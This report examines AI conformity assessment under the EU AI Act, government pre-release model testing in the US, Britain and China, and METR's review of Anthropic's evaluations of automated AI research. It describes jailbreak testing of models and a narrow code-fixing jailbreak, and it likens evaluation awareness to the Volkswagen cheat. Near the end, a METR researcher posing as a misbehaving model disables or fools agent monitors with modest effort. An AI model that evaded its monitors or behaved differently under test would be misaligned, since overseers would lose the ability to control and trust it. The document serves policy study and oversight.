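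CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose members are national standards organisations, write the standards. They published their first standard in support of the Act, on quality management, in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the quality management standard's listing to 14 October.

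The drafts on other subjects are at the enquiry stage, when national members and other interested parties can comment. They include CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and two drafts listed by iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity and *prEN 18229-1* on keeping logs.

| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In force, with a presumption of conformity |
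| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began in May 2026; publication forecast for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began in May 2026; publication forecast for May 2027 |

The timetable is tight. The Commission took about three months to list the quality management standard. If it lists the logging standard as quickly, that standard would gain its presumption of conformity around the end of August 2027, three months before the first deadline. According to a sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the responsible committee has published 18 standards and is still developing 35, though not all of them support the Act's requirements.

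In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard after a positive enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. Companies may therefore have to use a first edition with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. That is probably better than having no standard in December 2027, but it weakens the case for presuming that anyone who follows the standard complies with the law.

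A provider that follows EN 18286 today gets a presumption of conformity only for its quality management system. The European Commission's request for standards also covers Articles 9 to 15, which include the requirements on risk management and accuracy. If biometric systems had to comply now, their providers could not choose internal control, because no complete set of standards exists yet.

Even a complete set of standards is unlikely to contain many minimum scores. EN 18286 applies to every sector, and the same minimum accuracy would make no sense for marking exams, ranking applicants and controlling a power grid. General standards can specify how to choose a metric, how to calculate its uncertainty and what to record. VDE, a German engineering and certification organisation, says that a planned standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, will list the types of evidence needed for each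 requirement. That would make assessments more consistent but would not set the required scores.

The more detail these standards contain, the more it matters who writes them. Critics have complained that standard-setting committees are hard to observe and draw on too narrow a range of experts, and the European Ombudsman has examined such a complaint about the AI committee. These committees may settle questions about bias in hiring as points of method, when the same questions would provoke a public argument in a parliament.

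### What ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST guidance add

Many AI companies already advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI work. An outside auditor checks, for example, that the company assesses the risks and impacts of its systems, assigns people to deal with them and reviews whether its procedures work.

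An auditor certifying a company's management system may confirm that the company has a procedure for testing models and follows it, but the certificate doesn't show how accurate a model is, how often it deceives users or whether its safeguards withstand attack. The company could follow its procedure and still release a model with poor results. Jacobs and colleagues explain that European accreditation uses one standard for organisations that audit management systems and another for those that certify products. Europe's accreditation bodies prefer the product standard for the AI Act's notified-body procedure because that procedure involves examining a system's technical documentation as well as the company's management.

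Good management still affects safety. Anthropic's weapons filters missed contractors' chats, which is the kind of fault a management system is meant to catch. But Anthropic already had its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, announced in January 2025, when it introduced the filters. This case shows that a certificate is weak evidence that any particular safeguard is working, though it doesn't show that certification is useless.

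An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives for AI, whereas CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *prEN 18286*, says that "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. A certified company will have done some of the work, but it still has to meet the requirements that its certified system doesn't cover.

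NIST, the US standards agency, offers advice on testing, but following it does not lead to a certificate or a legal presumption of conformity. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 recommends that organisations document their test sets, metrics and tools, measure performance in conditions similar to those of actual use, and record how far the results can be generalised. It also recommends involving assessors who did not build the system. In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models, which covers choosing benchmarks, running the tests and reporting the results.

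This advice concerns the quality of the evidence more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The recruitment company could use it to improve its test, for example by reporting that all 2,000 applications came from one country. The advice sets no limit on the gap between men and women, so the company still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, as it does under the European rules.

### When certification has failed

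The best-known failure of a notified body involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. They carried the CE mark, and hundreds of thousands of women around the world received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It didn't examine PIP's purchasing records or have the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

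In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but they had to act if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements. A French appeal court later found that TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had been negligent.

Many scholars draw a lesson about incentives from the PIP case. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. A strict body risks losing customers to a more lenient one, because under the Act most providers who need a notified body can choose any that is qualified. The PIP case also shows that an assessor can miss problems by checking documents and procedures instead of the product.

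Defenders can reply that PIP deceived its auditors and that the EU then changed the rules. Since 2021, the EU's medical device regulation has required notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years and to test samples. National authorities also supervise the notified bodies. Under the AI Act, a notified body can test the system itself. It is also easier to confirm that the software on sale is identical to the version tested than to check the silicone in every implant.

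That reply is convincing about fraud but less so about incentives, since the provider still chooses and pays the assessor. The AI Act's procedure also requires periodic audits but does not expressly require unannounced ones. However, the objection applies even more strongly to internal control, which most providers of systems listed in Annex III will use, because a notified body with a conflict of interest is still more independent than a company assessing its own product.

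The Volkswagen scandal of 2015 is a closer parallel to evaluation awareness. About 11 million diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. The laboratory measurements were accurate but didn't reflect emissions on the road. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during normal driving, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure. Article 9 of the AI Act permits testing in real-world conditions but doesn't require it. A provider whose system may behave differently under test would have good reason to do such testing.

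### Models without an intended purpose

This scheme starts from the system's intended purpose, which determines whether the system is high-risk, which risks the provider has to consider and which thresholds are appropriate. A lift carries people between floors, and its maker can test it for that. A general-purpose model can write poems, rank applicants or mark exams, and its developer doesn't know in advance which of these a customer will want. No single pass mark could show that the model is suitable for all these uses.

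The Act therefore applies conformity assessment only to the systems that companies build on the model. This works fairly well for the recruitment company, which can test its software on real applications without understanding how the model works, just as a carmaker can test brakes that another firm supplied. But some of the recruitment company's questions are about the model itself, such as whether the training data included the test applications or whether next month's update will change the results.

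The Omnibus therefore strengthened the duty to share information. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are generally exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The Omnibus also added fines for breaking these duties.

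The scheme works less well when the user chooses the purpose. If an employer pastes CVs into a general chatbot and asks which applicants to interview, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and may legally become its provider, which would mean having to test it and sign a declaration. The chatbot's maker would then have to hand over documentation, explain known failures and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use could be enough to remove that duty, and the employer would then have a provider's obligations but little means of fulfilling them.

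Agents make this more common because one product can do many jobs. The European Commission says that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the high-risk rules can apply to it. But if its maker sells it for general office work, the classification may depend on the task a customer gives it. The maker can use the instructions to rule out every use in Annex III at almost no cost, whereas testing the agent for all of them would be extremely expensive.

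The EU has begun to adapt the assessment procedure to such products. Under the Omnibus, notified bodies must specify the kinds of AI they are competent to assess, using a list of codes that includes one for generative systems and one that covers agents. If one company makes both the model and a system that needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is generally responsible for arranging the assessment but must delegate the work to a notified body. This should help match assessors to the technology, but they will still need to be told what a system is for before they can decide whether it has passed.

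## Testing by governments before release in the United States, Britain and China

In the United States, Britain and China, government staff test some models before public release. European law leaves most testing to companies, and officials may not see a frontier model's results until the model goes on sale. American and British testers mainly measure how much a model could help someone carry out an attack, while Chinese officials mainly check whether it will produce forbidden content. Only China makes passing a test a general condition of release, although the US government twice kept models from customers by other means in 2026.

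| | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI; for hacking ability, agencies that include the National Security Agency (NSA) | The AI Security Institute (AISI) | The company, then the internet regulator |
| What access they get | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | The service the public will use, with documents about its training data |
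| What they measure | Abilities that bear on national security, and safeguards | Dangerous abilities, and safeguards | Mostly forbidden or discriminatory content |
| Whether a bad result can stop a release | Not under the testing schemes themselves | No | Yes |

### CAISI and the limits on what it publishes

By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among them, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the five as every major American frontier lab. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. According to NIST, they also allow for work in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

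For CAISI's first 40 or so evaluations, developers frequently supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so CAISI must test the public version separately to find out whether its safeguards work. The developer decides what to do about any problem CAISI finds, since NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. CAISI did not explain what had changed in its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Tech giants agree to US government AI testing* (2026).

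In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the White House's directive came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. After reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House, in *CAISI Letter* (2026), to let it publish as much as possible. He wrote that other researchers build on CAISI's work and that it had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

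Secrecy is easier to justify for some of this work than for the rest. A detailed account of how an unreleased model breaks into a browser could help an attacker. But anyone can download and test DeepSeek's open-weight models, so a hostile government could discover for itself most of what a report on their flaws would reveal.

When CAISI doesn't publish its results, readers also have to rely on descriptions from the companies it tests. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards on its model Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That summary may well be accurate, but without a report from CAISI, readers can't see how long the researchers spent testing, what they tried, or whether they had reservations that Anthropic left out.

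### The classified cyber benchmark

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 created a separate scheme for testing models' hacking ability. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark and work with developers to design a voluntary process based on it. NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials their 30 days of access and work with them to choose which trusted partners get the model early. Power grid operators, for example, could then find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers have the same tool.

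An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the administration dropped a stricter version after industry complained of overregulation. A 90-day wait could leave a company's model well behind a rival's. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of task that models can complete grows by more than three-quarters in 90 days, compared with about a fifth in 30. Thirty days should be enough for the tests, since the benchmark covers only cyber abilities and testers can automate much of that work.

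The order attaches no duty to the "covered" label and doesn't specify what happens if the government objects to what it finds. Officials can't cite the order's section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory licence, but a later clause expressly preserves any powers they have under other laws, so the order doesn't ban mandatory licensing altogether.

Officials finished the scheme's framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August, staff went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would learn the details, which were expected to include rules on confidentiality and on protecting the models from theft. The framework was still unpublished on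 10 September, according to CBS News.

### Two interventions in June

While agencies were still writing the framework, the government intervened in two releases by other means.

Before Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff attacked the model's safeguards for weeks, spending thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of requests. On 12 June the US government nevertheless banned all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone.

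The government's letter gave no details of its concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the cause was a narrow jailbreak: asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. It had seen the method uncover a few minor, already known flaws, and found that other public models could uncover them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, hardly any new frontier model could be released. The government may have known something it didn't share. But if Anthropic's description is right, its argument is strong, because no developer has safeguards that stop every narrow jailbreak.

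The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had built a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. According to the Commerce Secretary's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on future model releases and to report malicious activity. The newspaper calls the case the first major use of export controls directly on AI models instead of on chips.

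In the other case, the government stepped in before release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. About 20 companies got access at first. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. The general release followed on 9 July, two weeks after the request became public. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

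The testing schemes don't give the government power to stop a release, but it can use export controls to do so. It can also ask a company to hold a release back, and the company may feel pressure to agree if a competitor has just lost two products overnight.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes it as the best-funded government AI body in the world. AISI has no power to demand a model or block one, and developers give it early access voluntarily. Its influence comes from finding problems developers want to fix and from publishing some of what it learns.

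In September 2025 OpenAI reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that it had changed its software or retrained its classifiers in response to some of them. Anthropic reported the same month that it had restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, because fixing that one vulnerability would not have been enough. These are the companies' own accounts, but they have little reason to exaggerate how many weaknesses an outsider found. A developer that disagreed with AISI's findings could still have released its model unchanged.

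AISI's dependence on goodwill became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test new models before the institute did. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an American official as saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted time to make sure American systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations.

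Politico, which broke the story, reported that American testers were to go before British ones. When the Telegraph reported in October that the administration had reversed its position, it said the administration had originally asked developers not to share models with AISI at all before release. The two versions may have the same effect in practice, because British testers would never see a model early if American testing lasted until the day of release. Even if American testing ended sooner, a 30-day review followed by the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most tests would take about two months, and a developer racing its competitors would be tempted to skip the part that no law requires.

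After the reversal, American developers can give AISI early access to their models without going against the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic, at least, seems to have resumed giving early access, since AISI's December report included results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. But US government decisions caused Britain to lose and then regain access to one of the world's most capable models within weeks.

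### China's filing tests and pass marks

Of the three countries, only China sets numerical pass marks for releasing a chatbot. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any service offered to the Chinese public that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This includes nearly every general chatbot. The measures don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so a Chinese laboratory's most capable model may face no official test.

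The company first does its own assessment or hires someone to do it, and then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the documents and test the model with their own questions, and then the national office decides. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed this filing process, according to the regulator.

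The numbers come from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. It lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, discriminating by sex or region, and revealing trade secrets. The company has to write its own banks of test questions and then draw random samples from them.

| What the company samples | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
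| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

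A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025. The figures above come from the 2024 document, so a company filing now should use the ones in the standard. Both texts are formally voluntary, but a company that ignored them would have trouble completing the filing.

A model could pass all the other tests on answers by refusing anything sensitive, so the document also requires it to answer ordinary questions on topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups (the last row of the table). American and European rules have no comparable limit on refusals, and Anthropic's users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad.

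The pass marks are imprecise because each test uses only a sample of questions. A model that would refuse 93% of the questions it should refuse falls short of the 95% standard, but it would still pass on about one in ten samples of 300 questions. A company that could draw three samples and submit the best would pass with this model more than a quarter of the time. The company also wrote the questions, which gives it an easier way to improve the score. Officials' own questions are a check on this, as long as companies can't predict them.

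A 95% refusal rate may be adequate for offensive content, where each bad answer does limited harm. It would be too low for weapons, because an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting an answer within 14 independent attempts. TC260-003 tells companies to pay attention to malicious software, biological and chemical weapons, and models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. China has set exact numbers for the risks that are easiest to score with a list of questions. The American benchmark covers one of the risks for which China has no pass mark, but its threshold is secret.

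### One agency and a secret threshold

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected to the NSA's role in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). He wrote that the label of covered frontier model isn't voluntary because the NSA applies it "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A developer can decline only the next step, which is handing over the model. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn why its model qualified.

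Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that an intelligence agency, the NSA, makes the final decision rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA therefore both writes the test and applies it, whereas European product law has standards bodies write the test and someone else apply it. The NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computers, and a model that finds unknown flaws would help it do so. That gives the agency a reason to want early access whether or not the model is dangerous to Americans. The order calls for limits on how the government may use the models but leaves the details to the unpublished framework.

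Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by rules that are both secret and voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Smaller labs were unhappy that companies outside the August meeting couldn't know what the framework contained (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Unlike its larger competitors, a start-up that doesn't know where the threshold lies can't plan for a month's delay.

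The government hasn't publicly explained why it keeps its cyber benchmark secret, but there are good reasons to do so. Developers could train on published questions, deliberately or not, and the scores would then lose their meaning. OpenAI had to build a new test for Astra because the model might have seen the older flaws. Publishing a benchmark built on unknown flaws would also reveal those flaws to attackers. And since the label imposes no duty under the order, a developer that thinks its model was wrongly included can decline to take part.

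The first two reasons justify keeping the tests secret, but the threshold can still be published. OpenAI describes its Critical level for cyberattacks in a few public sentences without revealing any test. The NSA could do the same, and could let a second agency with security clearance rerun the tests when a developer disputes a result. CAISI would be an obvious choice. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith instead of verifiable evidence. The same objection applies to a threshold that only the agency that set it can check.

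The argument that companies can decline testing is weaker now than it was in early June. After the export controls on Fable 5, a developer has to wonder what will happen to a model that the NSA has labelled and that the government hasn't been allowed to examine.

### Whether testing is becoming licensing

TNW, a technology news site, argues that the secret benchmark, the undisclosed threshold and the 30-day preview amount to a de facto gate. People who fear this outcome expect officials to turn an offer of testing into a request, then into a condition, without a vote in Congress. In a post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". If officials choose which 20 companies get a new tool first, those companies' competitors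 have to wait for it.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the limited preview of GPT-5.6 voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. The delay was short, and OpenAI's changes may have made the model safer. Other observers think the government is doing too little. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described the order as a sign that those who want to speed up AI were still in charge.

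Since then, the United States has mostly moved towards more control. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord six companies signed with Trump in September created no new regulatory requirements, but on 9 October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. In December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. These arrangements still fall far short of licensing. State laws on frontier models don't require a licence either, though the proposed MONITOR Act would.

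Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, even though it lost two of its own products for more than two weeks. It asks for a process set out in statute that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". A licensing law would normally set the standard a company had to meet and a time limit for officials, require them to give reasons, and let the company appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, so its position is reasonably consistent. Companies already face some of the burdens of licensing, so the fear that testing will lead to licensing is partly out of date.

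A better argument against a licence is that the tests can't support one. A regulator that had to approve every release would need to decide that each model was safe enough, and failing to make a model do something dangerous is weak evidence of that when the model is close to the threshold. Officials might respond by refusing too many releases, or by setting pass marks for whatever they can count, as the Chinese rules do. A narrower law could avoid part of this problem by letting the government delay a release only when its testers had shown a specific danger, such as a working attack on a hardened browser. The delay would end on a set date unless a court extended it.

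## Outside review of developers' evaluations

Government testers see some models before release, but developers usually rely on their own tests, surveys and internal records to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders can check that decision only if the developer shares this material with them. The best-documented case is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. METR reviewed the evidence on it twice in 2026 and had far more access the second time.

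### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic uses its models to help build their successors. If the models become good enough at this, each new one will arrive sooner and speed up work on the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Each round would leave less time to check that the newest model is safe before it helps build the next one.

The threshold is meant to give early warning of this. Anthropic crosses it if its models can fully substitute for its research staff, or if AI doubles its rate of progress. In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, Rodriguez describes the second condition as making two years of progress in one. A doubling counts whether Anthropic has observed it or only expects it.

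Anthropic's promises to delay development and its firm requirement for outside review apply only to models that have crossed this threshold. Anthropic itself determines whether a model has crossed it, and therefore whether outside review can become compulsory.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes a weaker promise for risk reports in general, to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review, but thezvi noted that it had not done so when the August report came out. METR examined the evidence at Anthropic's invitation.

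### The February survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. By then its models had passed most of its tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

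Anthropic gave METR the unpublished survey questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The published result would have been the same if all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, which is too high to call very low.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title named the threshold at stake, and the table with the key question was about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Five employees nevertheless initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had changed their minds or had been thinking of a different or easier threshold. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It found no sign of strong pressure, but noted that Anthropic had followed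 up only with the people whose answers implied more risk.

One of the five never went back to answer the question directly. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as negative. Anthropic was expected to correct the wording, and METR dropped the point from an updated version of the review.

METR's more basic objection to the argument was that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

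Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. Evidence from public use doesn't exist for unreleased models, and by August Anthropic also had to assess a model that it planned never to release.

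### The August report and what it left out

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, including the internal Model 2. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research but was noticeably less confident in it, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models.

The remaining measures of Model 2 conflicted. On an internal test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. But on the AECI, an index that combines many benchmark scores, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and neglected many general skills. If so, the index would understate the ability that matters most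 for this threshold.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had concluded AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. This claim is about the whole company's work, so a test of a single model can't settle it.

In November, METR published its review of this part of the report. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

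This could happen without a false statement. For example, the public report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", but Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it did the calculation with Anthropic's private figures. Few readers would have guessed that the result was so close to 2, and no estimate of this kind is precise enough to distinguish the two values.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

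METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger project to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and computing use, staff surveys, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR also conducted about 15 interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

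METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The most precise evidence it could publish was the AECI, an index that had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is loosely treated as a range of probabilities, there is about a 40% chance that the index was growing more than twice as fast as before.

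The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone who saw only the public models could argue for that view, thezvi writes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

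Staff surveys supported the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Employees using the most capable internal model reported that, on average, they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had said in its spring review that it doubted people could judge such effects accurately. Even if the employees were right, a twelvefold gain in their productivity corresponded to only about a twofold gain in the company's progress, so productivity surveys are a poor way to measure whether this threshold has been reached.

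#### How solid the estimate is

Rodriguez summarises a different reading of the benchmark scores by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously.

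Comparisons with other companies also make the acceleration look smaller. Anthropic may have been catching up with rivals after a slow period, in which case some of its speed would be temporary. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced after checking it against public data.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the rate of progress has doubled, AI alone would then have raised it about 1.8-fold. A company could therefore place itself just above or just below a factor of two by choosing whether to count the whole speed-up or only the part due to AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR's staff disagreed with one another about some of the evidence.

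These disputes give more reason to doubt that anyone can say exactly when Anthropic reached a factor of two than to doubt that it was close. An early-warning threshold should require only that the company was close.

### Anthropic declares the threshold met

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed the threshold.

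The other condition, full substitution for research staff, was still some way from being met. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. The acceleration came mostly from AI assisting people, a possibility that METR had said the February report missed.

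The threshold counts expected acceleration, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for proof of it. This is useful for an early warning, but it makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders can rerun a test, but to check a forecast they need data on the company's internal trends and its plans for the next model. METR had some of this material, and the public had almost none.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in the filing that it was evaluating the implications and didn't commit to a particular response. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, had promised on 5 November to publish the company's own analysis and new safety and security measures within weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

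### Access, time and expertise

When METR reviewed the August report's misalignment argument in October, it had only the report. For its February review of automated research, it also had the survey questions, which showed that "unlikely" could mean a 49% chance. With the internal benchmark scores, it could redo Anthropic's calculation.

Working inside a company can reveal still more, including things that no one could learn from a written description of its software. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that watches for severe misbehaviour by AI agents. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once, so METR concluded that current models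 would find it very hard to do the same.

Even in the autumn assessment, Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and in a few cases withheld relevant information. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed data. This is a good argument for giving reviewers deep access, but it also means that METR might have changed its view again if it had seen the missing data.

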